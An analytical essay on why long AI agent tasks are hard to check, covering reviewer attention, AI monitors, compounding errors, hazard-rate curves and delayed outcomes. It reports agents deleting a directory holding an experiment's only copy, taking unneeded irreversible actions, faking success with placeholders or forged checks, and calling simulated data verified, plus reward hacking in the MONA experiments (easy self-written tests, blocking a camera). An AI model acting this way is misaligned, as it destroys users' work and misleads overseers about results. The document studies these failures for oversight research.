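The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention. If so, doubling the load should halve the share of work that receives it, from 39% to about 20%, which is close to the actual figure of 21%.

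This supports a modified form of premise 1. Reviewers do run out of capacity, but at this company the cause was the number of changes, not their length. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which is still short. The total amount of material exhausts a reviewer, and long tasks are only one source of it. Someone with two hours to spare would struggle to read 80 unrelated spreadsheets, just as they would with one 40-hour analysis.

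He and colleagues did not count defects, so nobody knows how many slipped through, but the indirect signs are reassuring. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers opened no more bug fixes relative to new features in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or the defects may take longer than a week or two to show up. The human reviews may also never have caught much. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of code reviews failed to find bugs in changes that were approved.

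According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), older research on code review finds that the size of a change, how widely its edits are scattered and how its author presents it all affect the burden on reviewers and the defects they detect. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* adds that reviewers are more likely to miss something when an author bundles unrelated changes together. Scatter and bundling are distinct from length, since an author can often reduce both without writing less code.

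Studies of review time are hard to use for premise 1 because they usually measure waiting as well as reading. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) divides the time between the submission of a change and the decision on it by the number of lines in thousands. If a 100-line change waits two days for a reviewer who then reads it in ten minutes, this measure gives 480 hours per thousand lines, although the reviewer read at a rate of about 1 hour and 40 minutes per thousand lines.

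The data from He and colleagues have the same problem, but they contain one useful comparison. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than other changes of the same size by the same developer in the same month. Developers may understand AI-written code less well and take longer to answer questions about it, or AI-written changes may be more complicated in ways that a line count misses.

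The trend extends beyond the company, which is an extreme case with unlimited AI budgets and a public target. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They argue that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Comment counts are an imperfect measure, since a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. But when a reviewer approves code without comment, outsiders can't tell whether they read it carefully or not at all, and the company records both as review.

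### Which decisions need a person's attention

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, released in October 2026, to test whether an AI monitor can point out the decisions that a user should look at when there is too much work to read in full. One part contains the 500 alterations that changed what software did without causing its tests to fail. In another part, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's documentation, and the monitor had to find the choices in the software that the documentation no longer covered. For instance, deleting a rule about how to score unanswered questions could reverse an evaluation's ranking of models.

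The third part, which is closest to everyday use, contains 100 coding sessions in which a real user objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's cleanup routine risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep. The researchers cut off each record just before the objection and asked the monitor to name the decision and point to the evidence for it. In effect, a decision needs attention if a user later complained about it. This standard is sensible because it relies on what users cared about, but it leaves out every decision that no user noticed. If the user with the 40-hour analysis never counts the rows, they will never complain about step 12, and their session could not appear in the benchmark.

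When monitors read the raw records of these sessions, the best of the eight models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the sessions. Sun and colleagues then used a program to sort each record into activities and link each activity to its evidence before the monitor read it. The best result then rose to 61%.

The study also compared short session records with long ones, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how length affects checking. For three of the models, the average success rate was 67% on the shortest third of sessions and 42% on the longest third. The typical record was about 9,500 tokens long in the first group and 86,000 in the second. Scores for locating altered code also fell, from 0.56 to 0.43, as the amount of code grew. Each case in that part of the study contained exactly five alterations, so in larger cases the monitor had to find the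 same number of faults in more code.

These results fit premise 1, but the reviewers were AI models, and people may lose accuracy faster or slower. Long coding sessions may also contain subtler decisions than short ones. Sorting the evidence raised the average on the longest sessions from 42% to 53%, so at least part of the difficulty was finding the relevant material.

Sun and colleagues also tried their method on five research tasks based on real problems. In one, data meant for testing a model had leaked into its training. In another, a new method scored higher than the old one, but the two had unequal search budgets, so the gain could not be attributed entirely to the new method. OpenAI's Codex agent reported the key problem in all five tasks with the review tool attached, but in none without it. With only five chosen cases, these results show that the tool can work but not how often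 it would.

### What two more hours would buy

A user with two hours cannot read the full trajectory of the 40-hour analysis. A record of 86,000 tokens contains perhaps 65,000 words, which would take more than four hours to read at 250 words a minute, and this trajectory could well be longer. With 20 hours, the user would have 15 minutes for each of the 80 steps and would probably reach the line in step 12 that drops every incomplete record.

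A reviewer may read the line that contains a mistake and not recognise it as one. Suppose the code drops incomplete records from a household survey in which poorer families often left the income question blank. Someone who knows the survey would see at once that the results now describe richer families. A statistician who doesn't know it might read the same line and move on, because dropping incomplete records is common practice. The statistician would gain little from more hours with the code, but might catch the mistake after talking for ten minutes with the person who ran the survey.

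The user might also have caught the mistake without reading any code, by comparing the number of records before and after each step. That comparison takes a few lines of code whether the analysis is four hours long or 40, and with it, two hours would have been plenty.

Different checkers can miss the same error because they lack time, context or a suitable test. To find out how much length contributes to missed errors, researchers could give reviewers more time and see which errors they still miss. No such result exists for the METR patches or for the papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study. Those studies do show that people find serious faults in work that is short or quick to read, including faults that automatic tests had missed. The evidence that length makes errors harder to catch is mainly that reviewers at one company have a fixed amount of attention and that AI monitors become less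 accurate as work gets longer.

A monitor would still be worth having. Redoing four steps at random would catch step 12 only one time in 20, while a monitor that did as well on this analysis as the improved ones did on the longest coding sessions would point to the right evidence about half the time. That improvement depends on the skill carrying over from software to data analysis and on the user understanding the evidence. In the other half of cases, the monitor would flag other steps or none, and the user would have even less reason to look at step 12.

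## How errors accumulate over a long task

Premise 2 claims both that errors accumulate over a long task and that they may stay hidden. Either claim could be true without the other. An agent might fail at most long tasks, but in ways that anyone would notice. It might also fail at only a few long tasks and have those failures go undetected.

### Eighty steps in a row

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and all n steps must be right, its chance of success is p^n. An agent that is right 99% of the time on each step would get through all 80 steps of the 40-hour data analysis in 45% of attempts. At 99.9% per step it would succeed in 92% of attempts, and at 90% it would succeed in about one attempt in 4,600.

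*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) solves the formula for the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability p has probability s of completing a task of about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For 50% success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. This gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the tasks that the agent can complete ten times as long. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling.

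The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, and that any error makes the whole task fail. Real tasks break all three assumptions.

Suppose the agent never fails at 79 of the 80 steps but handles the incomplete records correctly only 20% of the time. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but its chance of completing the task successfully is 20% instead of 45%. All of the risk comes from one hard decision, which would be just as risky in a one-hour task. Long tasks may fail more often partly because they are more likely to contain a decision like this, not just because small risks add up.

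Correcting errors matters as much as avoiding them. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.5%, and it completes the analysis 67% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it succeeds 92% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

### From steps to a hazard rate

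Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the time a person would need instead. His model has a constant hazard rate, which means that the chance of a fatal error in the next minute of work, given none so far, is the same throughout the task. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(-t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Every additional h of work halves the chance of success, and doubling the length of any task squares it. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which is why an agent with a one-day horizon does not have a two-day horizon.

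This curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord saw the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consisted of many subtasks, that failing any one meant failing the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Success rates for the people METR timed did not follow the curve. About half of them succeeded on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, about 6% would have succeeded at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

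He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton, who used a standard curve from survival analysis called the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 2^(-(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for the models, and the estimate for people was 0.37. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

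The next table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours. The third is the one METR uses. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the curve's average steepness as roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a b of about 0.87 in METR's horizon formula.

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | Success at 32 hours | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
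| Constant hazard | 92% | 6% | 7 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 82% | 20% | 25 seconds |
| METR's curve, b = 0.87 | 86% | 23% | 2.4 minutes |

A falling hazard improves the outlook for long tasks and worsens it for short ones. On the 40-hour analysis, the agent's chance of success is 3% with a constant hazard, 16% on the Weibull curve and 20% on METR's. For work that needs 99% reliability, the horizon is about a 70th of the 50% horizon if the hazard is constant, but less than a thousandth of it on the Weibull curve. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, the rate METR measured for models since 2024, an agent's 99% horizon would take about two and a half years to reach today's 50% horizon on the Weibull curve, compared with a year and a half if the hazard is constant. This assumes that k stays the same. Ord notes that k has barely changed as models have improved, and that the gains have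 come from a lower hazard at every point in the task.

A person with an eight-hour horizon and a k of 0.37 would succeed on 31% of 32-hour tasks, 1.5 times as often as the agent on the Weibull curve. The same formula puts the person's 99% horizon at a third of a second, shorter than any task in METR's collection, so these curves are not reliable at the far end.

### Why the data fit both curves

The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the existing results about equally well, though METR's fits slightly better. They meet at the 50% horizon by definition, and for the agent in the table they stay within about four percentage points of each other from one hour to 32 hours. Most of the useful data comes from this middle range, because tasks that an agent always passes or always fails are of little use for determining the curve's shape.

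The curves diverge on very short and very long tasks. On tasks of 2.4 minutes, METR's curve predicts one failure in 100 attempts and the Weibull predicts about three. Telling these rates apart would take hundreds of attempts at unrelated tasks of that length, and a few badly worded tasks or faulty scoring programs could hide the difference. On tasks of 800 hours, or nearly five working months, METR's curve predicts one success in 56 attempts and the Weibull one in 59,000. An experiment could easily detect a gap that large, but METR's longest tasks are far shorter than 800 hours.

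Ord puts the 99% horizon under the Weibull at a twentieth of the horizon under METR's curve. The average values in the table give a ratio closer to a sixth, so the size of the disagreement depends on the choice of fitted values. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

Both curves imply a falling hazard, though METR's does so only when b is below 1. This does not show that an agent becomes more careful, or safer in any sense, as it works, because both fits use only the length of each task and whether the agent succeeded. They compare different tasks, not earlier and later moments in the same run.

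Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same hazard, that success rate would imply less than 1% success on 16-hour tasks, but the agent actually succeeds on 25%, and nearly all of those are tasks with the longer half-life. The measured hazard therefore falls steeply with task length, even though it is constant within every task.

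METR's data probably contain a mixture of tasks that suit an agent and tasks that don't. Nguyen and Fithian found that successes and failures cluster, as one would expect from such a mixture. A user whose agent has worked for 20 hours without a fatal error has more reason for confidence than at the start, but perhaps only because the task has turned out to be one the agent can do.

### Errors that lead to more errors

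Errors within a single run can also be dependent, because a mistake at one step may change the chance of a mistake at the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task too simple for planning or knowledge to be the problem. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between -99 and 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

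The error rate rose as the runs got longer, so the share of perfect runs fell faster than it would have at a constant error rate. The cause might have been the growing length of the record or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers in the record with answers that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record increased.

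A language model is more likely to make errors when its record already contains them, an effect called self-conditioning. The model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. In tests, larger models handled long records better. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their record was correct, but they still did worse when it contained errors.

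Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models' accuracy in reasoning mode stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to try to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that the models may have been less exposed to the mistakes because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record. Deleting the earlier record also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers helped only partly.

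Most agents now use reasoning models, so this form of the problem may already have shrunk. But an agent can't ignore its earlier results the way the Qwen3 models did when adding up numbers. In the 40-hour analysis, the agent has to fit its models to the file that step 12 produced, and if that file lacks the poorer households, careful reasoning at step 30 will not restore them.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), by Rahman, Kim and colleagues, gives error rates from more realistic work. The researchers collected 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use and biological data analysis. For the first two, they had every step labelled right or wrong. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

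These percentages don't prove that one error causes the next, because an agent stuck on something too hard for it will make several errors in a row for the same reason. Sinha and colleagues changed only the record, so their evidence on cause is stronger, but it comes from an artificial task. Together, the two studies make it likely that errors cause more errors in real work, but not that they raise the error rate to anywhere near 13 times normal.

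Whatever the cause, clustering makes error-free runs more common than p^n predicts. With the software engineering figures, just under 5% of steps would be wrong in the long run. If those errors were independent, an agent would get through 80 actions without a mistake only 2% of the time. Because they cluster, it would do so 9% of the time, but the runs that do contain errors would contain more of them on average.

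### What happens after the first mistake

Rahman and colleagues had human annotators mark the first mistake in each run, meaning the first decision that was wrong given what the agent knew at that point and that led away from a solution. About 1,120 runs contained such a mistake. The agent still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents acknowledged a mistake, they usually did so after an error message. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven.

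The averages combine very different results from different kinds of work. Software engineering agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, yet still solved the task in 72% of the runs that contained one. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake, but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests show a software agent when something is wrong and whether a repair has worked, while a terminal often shows neither. Within each kind of work, agents that noticed their mistake were at most two percentage points more likely to solve the task than agents that did not. Noticing an error seems to help little unless the agent can tell whether its fix is right.

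If the explanation is correct, it reverses part of the argument from length. In Premise 2, accumulated errors are a reason why long work is hard to check. In these runs, errors may have accumulated because nothing in the environment checked the work along the way. A long task with good tests at every stage could accumulate fewer errors than a shorter task with no tests. But the software tasks may also have been easier to rescue, and the study did not add or remove tests to distinguish between these explanations.

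These results deserve some caution. The preprint still contains unfilled placeholders, and it describes its findings on recovery and noticing as directional. AI judges, not people, decided whether an agent had noticed its mistake. Most of the runs came from 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 43% of the failed runs there was no single decisive mistake, so the account of one early error ruining the task fits only a little over half of the failures.

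The timing of the first mistake also varies. In the failed computer-use runs in the researchers' benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. In software engineering, it came at step 14 of 23. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that the median error came 18% of the way through. They also cite a study of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

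Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of their 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. No agent acted on it in 88% of those cases. In one run, an agent assigned to verify the distances to gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response completely removed the error.

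That last result overstates the problem because the sample contained only failures. If the agents had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. When Wang and colleagues compared their annotations with human ones, they found real errors that the agents had repaired before a different error made the run fail. Their annotator was also an AI model, and they had no human check of its agreement. The finding about ignored evidence is less affected by the choice of failed runs, and it is encouraging for anyone who has to check such work, because the evidence of an error is often in the record.

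### Damage in runs that pass

An agent can also do harm while completing a task. In one run from the study by Rahman and colleagues, the disk was full, so the agent deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

The researchers found 65 unsafe actions across all 2,518 runs, none of them necessary for the task. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Only 3 to 14 of the solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which AI judge assessed them. The range is wide because the two judges disagreed more about safety than about anything else.

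Rare damage of this kind matters more as tasks get longer, if each hour of work carries its own small chance of causing it. An outcome check would miss it, since the result is fine. A process check could miss it too, if the reviewer asks only whether each step helps with the task. More than half of the unsafe actions occurred in steps that the annotators had labelled correct, because deleting files to free up space does move the task forward.

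The researchers also saw agents fake success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. They found this mostly in open-ended, science-like tasks without an automatic test, where reviewers have the fewest ways to detect it.

### When agents check their own work

An agent could stop errors from accumulating by checking its work as it goes. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) examines when agents do this, using an audit of 193 runs, with 4,842 steps in total, on 45 computer tasks. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. GPT-5.5 estimated how much of the text at each step went into planning, acting, interpreting results, verifying and other activities.

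Verification never took up more than 14% of an agent's output. Agents did almost none at the start of a run and the most in the final stretch, so they mostly used it as a final check before stopping. In the 40-hour analysis, an agent with this habit would test its finished charts and summary but would not stop at step 12 to count the remaining records.

Runs with more verification did better. Shen and colleagues divided the runs into three equal groups by the share of output spent on verification. The pass rate was 36% in the lowest group and 74% in the highest, and every run that passed contained at least some verification. Failure can also cause a lack of verification, because an agent that is stuck has nothing finished to verify, so more checking would not necessarily double an agent's success.

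The audit also suggests why late checks may be less effective. The researchers sampled steps and had GPT-5.5 identify the earlier steps whose content the agent needed at each one. Over a run, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30, but the number the agent needed grew only from 1.4 to 3. By the end, about 14% of the record was relevant, down from 33%. An agent that checks its conclusions at the end, much like a human reviewer, has to find a few important decisions among many that no longer matter.

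Shen and colleagues built a system that verifies each subtask before relying on its result. It scored up to 6.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative they tried. But the system also divides the work differently and gives each agent a separate record, so early checking alone may not explain the improvement. A cleaner experiment would change only when the agent checks its work.

### What accumulated errors do to a reviewer

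Work can be checkable even when the success rate is low, because a user with a reliable test can discard the failures. If an agent completes an 80-step task 45% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will succeed 95% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, so the chance is somewhat lower.

More errors can make checking easier when the errors are visible. If one bad step in an 80-step task causes mistakes in 19 others, a quarter of the steps are wrong. A reviewer who redoes four steps at random then has a 69% chance of finding at least one mistake, compared with 5% if the first error had not spread.

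Step 12 is harder to catch because its effects don't look like errors. The agent may carry out every later step correctly on the remaining data, so each of those steps would pass a process check. In about 84% of the failed software engineering and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the last step was correct when judged on its own. The benchmarks' tests still caught these failures, but someone who read only the end of the record would have seen nothing wrong.

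AI reviewers also have difficulty tracing such a failure back to its source. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best of them picked exactly the right step in 27% of software engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. When answers within three steps of the right one were counted, the best results were around 50%. The researchers report that accuracy falls as runs get longer, though part of their evidence is a comparison with much shorter biology runs, which have fewer steps to choose from. Judging whether a run had failed at all was considerably easier, and the difficulty of that task did not depend on length in the same way.

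A small model trained on the human labels located mistakes better than the leading models did. Using it to choose among several attempts at each task in a computer-use benchmark raised the success rate from 82% for a single attempt to 90%. Models can evidently be trained to locate mistakes, at least in the kinds of work that people have already labelled.

An earlier check also leaves less work to redo. If the user compares the record counts right after step 12, the agent has to redo half an hour of work. If the user discovers the problem after reading the summary, the agent may also have to redo as many as 68 later steps, and the user has to check the new analysis in what remains of the two hours.

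## Work whose results come late

Premise 3 is that the outcomes of long work come late. Outcome delay is the time between finishing a piece of work and learning whether it succeeded. A researcher may choose the direction of a new project in an afternoon, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good. A team of programmers may take a year to write a large program but test it within minutes of finishing.

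Premise 3 is false as a general rule but more plausible as a tendency. The tests show whether the program works today, but the team won't know for some time whether customers want it or whether other programmers can maintain it. People rarely spend a year on something that matters for only a day, so long projects probably have more of these late outcomes than short ones. But plenty of quick decisions, such as hiring someone or turning down a grant application, have late outcomes too.

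Agents can do the work faster, but they usually can't shorten the wait for its results. Suppose the 40-hour data analysis recommends a change in how a school teaches maths, and the exam results arrive six months later. If a person does the analysis in a week, the school learns whether the advice was good after 27 weeks. If an agent does it overnight, the school still has to wait 26 weeks.

### What a delay does to learning

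In a working year of about 250 days, a learner who uses each result to guide the next attempt can make about 250 attempts if results take a day to arrive, but only two if they take six months.

Running many attempts in parallel produces more results but doesn't add rounds. With a six-month delay, running a thousand attempts at a time gives 2,000 results a year but only two chances to change course. This matters more when each choice builds on the result of an earlier one. Suppose a project involves ten choices between two options, and the best option at each stage depends on the choices before it. Someone who tries both options at every stage and keeps the better one needs only 20 attempts, but the ten rounds would take five years. To finish in one round, they would have to try all 1,024 combinations at once, or over a billion if the project had 30 choices.

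Parallel attempts are much more useful against luck. The longer the wait, the more time outside causes have to affect the result. Suppose good decisions succeed 60% of the time and bad ones 50%, because events nobody controls also affect the outcome. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 390 results of each kind to detect the difference reliably. If good decisions succeeded 90% of the time, about 20 of each would be enough. A developer could collect all 780 results in six months by running the projects side by side, but this works only if luck varies from project to project. A recession would affect all 780 at once, and adding more projects would not average it out.

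A long wait also makes credit assignment harder. The trajectory of the 40-hour analysis at least contains every step, but over several years other people make decisions that nobody records. A good research direction may fail because the lead researcher left, or someone may quietly change a poor one so that it succeeds.

Late results pose a further difficulty for AI developers, whose models change while they wait. A company that waits two years to find out whether a model gave good advice will probably have replaced that model by then. It could still train a newer model on the result, but the newer model might never have given that advice.

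### Effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra addressed part of this problem in a 2020 draft report on when AI might transform the economy. She asked how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable model. The answer depended partly on what she called the effective horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* describes her report as the first discussion of horizons that its authors know of.

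Training makes small changes to a model and keeps those that improve its performance. The effective horizon length is the average amount of data the model must process before the developer can tell, with a given level of confidence, whether such a change has made it better or worse. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, each roughly as much experience as a person has in one second.

A model that learns to predict the next word has a very short effective horizon because it gets feedback on every word. A model that plays a game and is scored only at the end gets no feedback until the game is over. If luck plays a large part, it may need many games before the effect of a change becomes clear, so the effective horizon can be much longer than the task.

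In Cotra's framework, the computing power needed for training is

C = F × H × D

where F is the computing power that the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and D is the number of data points that training requires. If D is a billion and H is one second, the model needs about 32 years of experience. If H is one hour, it needs about 114,000 years. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to several years, so her forecast depended heavily on which of them a transformative model would need.

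Cotra's H differs from METR's 50% horizon, which describes the tasks that a finished model can do. It also differs from outcome delay, because a model processes no data while it sits idle. In the earlier web page trial, an agent might work for an hour and then wait a month for the result. The month adds nothing to H, but it limits the agent to about 12 rounds a year. Her framework accounts for the computation that sparse and noisy feedback requires, but not for the time spent waiting.

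AI Futures Project uses Cotra's idea to understand a difference between people and AI systems. People usually do better on a hard task with more time, but an AI system stops improving if the task is beyond its horizon. The short effective horizon of most training might help explain this plateau, although a general lack of ability would also produce it.

### Early signs of a late result

When a result takes a long time to arrive, people usually measure something that arrives sooner. Medicine has long done this and, unusually, has often checked afterwards how well it worked. In cancer trials, the result that matters most is usually how long patients live, but that can take many years to measure. Researchers often use a surrogate endpoint instead, such as whether tumours shrink or how long patients go before the disease gets worse.

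In 2015, Prasad, Kim and colleagues reviewed how well these measures predict survival, in *The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology*. They collected analyses that compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on survival across many trials. A correlation of 1 would mean that one effect could be predicted perfectly from the other, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the surrogate was no help. The 65 correlations they found were mostly disappointing:

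| Correlation with survival | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or lower | 34 | 52% |
| Between 0.7 and 0.85 | 16 | 25% |
| 0.85 or higher | 15 | 23% |

A surrogate with a correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in survival effects. In more than half the cases, then, the surrogate left at least half of the variation unexplained. The good surrogates worked for particular cancers and treatments, so researchers could not assume they would work for others.

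In a separate study that year, Kim and Prasad looked at 36 cancer drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration had based on surrogate endpoints between 2008 and 2012. After a median of 4.4 years, later trials had shown that five of the drugs improved survival. Eighteen had failed to show an improvement, and the effect of the other 13 was still unknown. Some of the 18 may work better than their trial results suggest, since patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug once their disease gets worse, which hides its benefit. Even so, the early measures evidently overstated the benefit of many of the drugs.

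Medicine could check its surrogates because it had hundreds of finished trials with both early and late results. Nobody has a comparable record for most of the long work that people now give to agents. Training a model on a surrogate also adds the risk of reward hacking, in which the model learns to improve the surrogate without doing the work well. Drug trials don't have this risk, because a drug can't learn to make a scan look better without treating the disease.

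In research, an early measure of an idea is how highly experts rate it before anyone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this measure in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, also in 2025. They recruited 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one idea from either a human expert or a language model and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers had rated the model's ideas higher before they were carried out. Afterwards, the scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every criterion, including novelty and expected effectiveness, and the model's lead disappeared.

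The early ratings thus favoured the model's ideas for qualities that the experiments did not confirm. The study is small, and a review of a four-page paper is itself only an early sign of whether an idea will matter in five years. But the study suggests that a developer who trained a model on experts' first impressions of its ideas could end up with a model whose ideas sound good but don't work.

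### Rewarding the step instead of its consequences

A developer could also ask an overseer to judge each step as it happens. Farquhar and colleagues propose training an agent this way in *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. They designed the method to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, but it also removes the need to wait for the final result.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action at time t if it leads to a high value of

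r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An action that earns nothing now can still be worthwhile if it leads to rewards later. The agent can therefore learn a plan that nobody understands, as long as the plan ends in a high score.

MONA removes all the later terms and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

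r^I(t) + r^A(t)

The first part is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved the agent's future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful.

At step 12 of the 40-hour analysis, dropping the incomplete records might make the later charts look cleaner and raise the final score the user gives. Ordinary training would then make the agent more likely to drop records next time. Under MONA, the final score isn't used to train step 12. If the overseer thinks dropping the records will damage the analysis, training makes the agent less likely to drop them, even if the finished report would have fooled the user.

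Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. When ordinary training rewarded the model for passing its own tests, it learned to write easy tests. In another, a simulated robot was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but with ordinary training it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes. MONA prevented both strategies without the overseer having to detect them.

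The method has drawbacks. The agent cannot learn a plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer, even if the plan is excellent. This is a serious limitation for research, where good ideas often look unpromising at first. The agent can also still exploit the overseer within a single step. If the overseer is the statistician who doesn't know the survey and approves of dropping incomplete records, MONA will train the agent to drop them. *MONA* argues that single-step reward hacking is easier to deal with than the multi-step kind, which may be true when a step is small enough to understand.

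Approving each step also takes time. At 90 seconds a step, an overseer would need two hours for each attempt at the analysis, which is as long as it would take to review the finished work. A developer would probably train a reward model to predict the overseer's approval, and the agent could then exploit the reward model's mistakes as well.

For work with late results, MONA replaces a slow measurement with a forecast. An experienced surgeon can probably say whether a cut was sensible without waiting five years to see how the patient does, but the cancer trials show that even careful early measures can predict late results poorly. How well MONA works therefore depends on how much the overseer already knows about a step's long-term effects, which they can only have learned from the late results of earlier work.

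### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues included the tasks of designing evaluations of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments, which call for judgement and have no automatic check. The press reported that models scored the arguments less well than people did and designed no evaluation that METR's researchers considered useful.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, also quotes METR's own, milder assessment. It says some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, are now "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both accounts can be right, since a design might meet a minimum standard without being one METR wants to use. METR's wording is the better guide to progress because it separates the newest models from older ones.

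The speed of that progress is hard to estimate because two verbal ratings a year apart don't give a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A verdict of useful or not useful can also hide improvement. If a design needs ten good features to be useful and models' designs go from two of them to eight, the verdict is still "not useful". When a slightly better model produces a design with all ten, it appears to have gained the skill all at once.

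The same threshold affects training, because a model learns nothing from attempts that all get the same score. Once some attempts are nearly good enough, the same grader can give them different scores from the rest. Some work that currently looks impossible to train on may therefore become trainable as models improve, even without a better check.

These tasks also test more than the effect of delay. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Designing an evaluation has both problems, because it is hard to say what makes an evaluation good and it may take months of use to find out whether one is. A philosophical argument has only the problem of ill-defined success, since no later event will settle whether the argument was sound. Weak results on both tasks could therefore be due entirely to vague goals.

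METR's researchers also judged the designs themselves rather than waiting to see whether the evaluations proved useful. Their scores are therefore early estimates of a result that comes later, much like the first ratings in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang. METR's staff design evaluations for a living and probably judge them better than most people would, but nobody has yet shown how well their scores predict which evaluations turn out to be informative.

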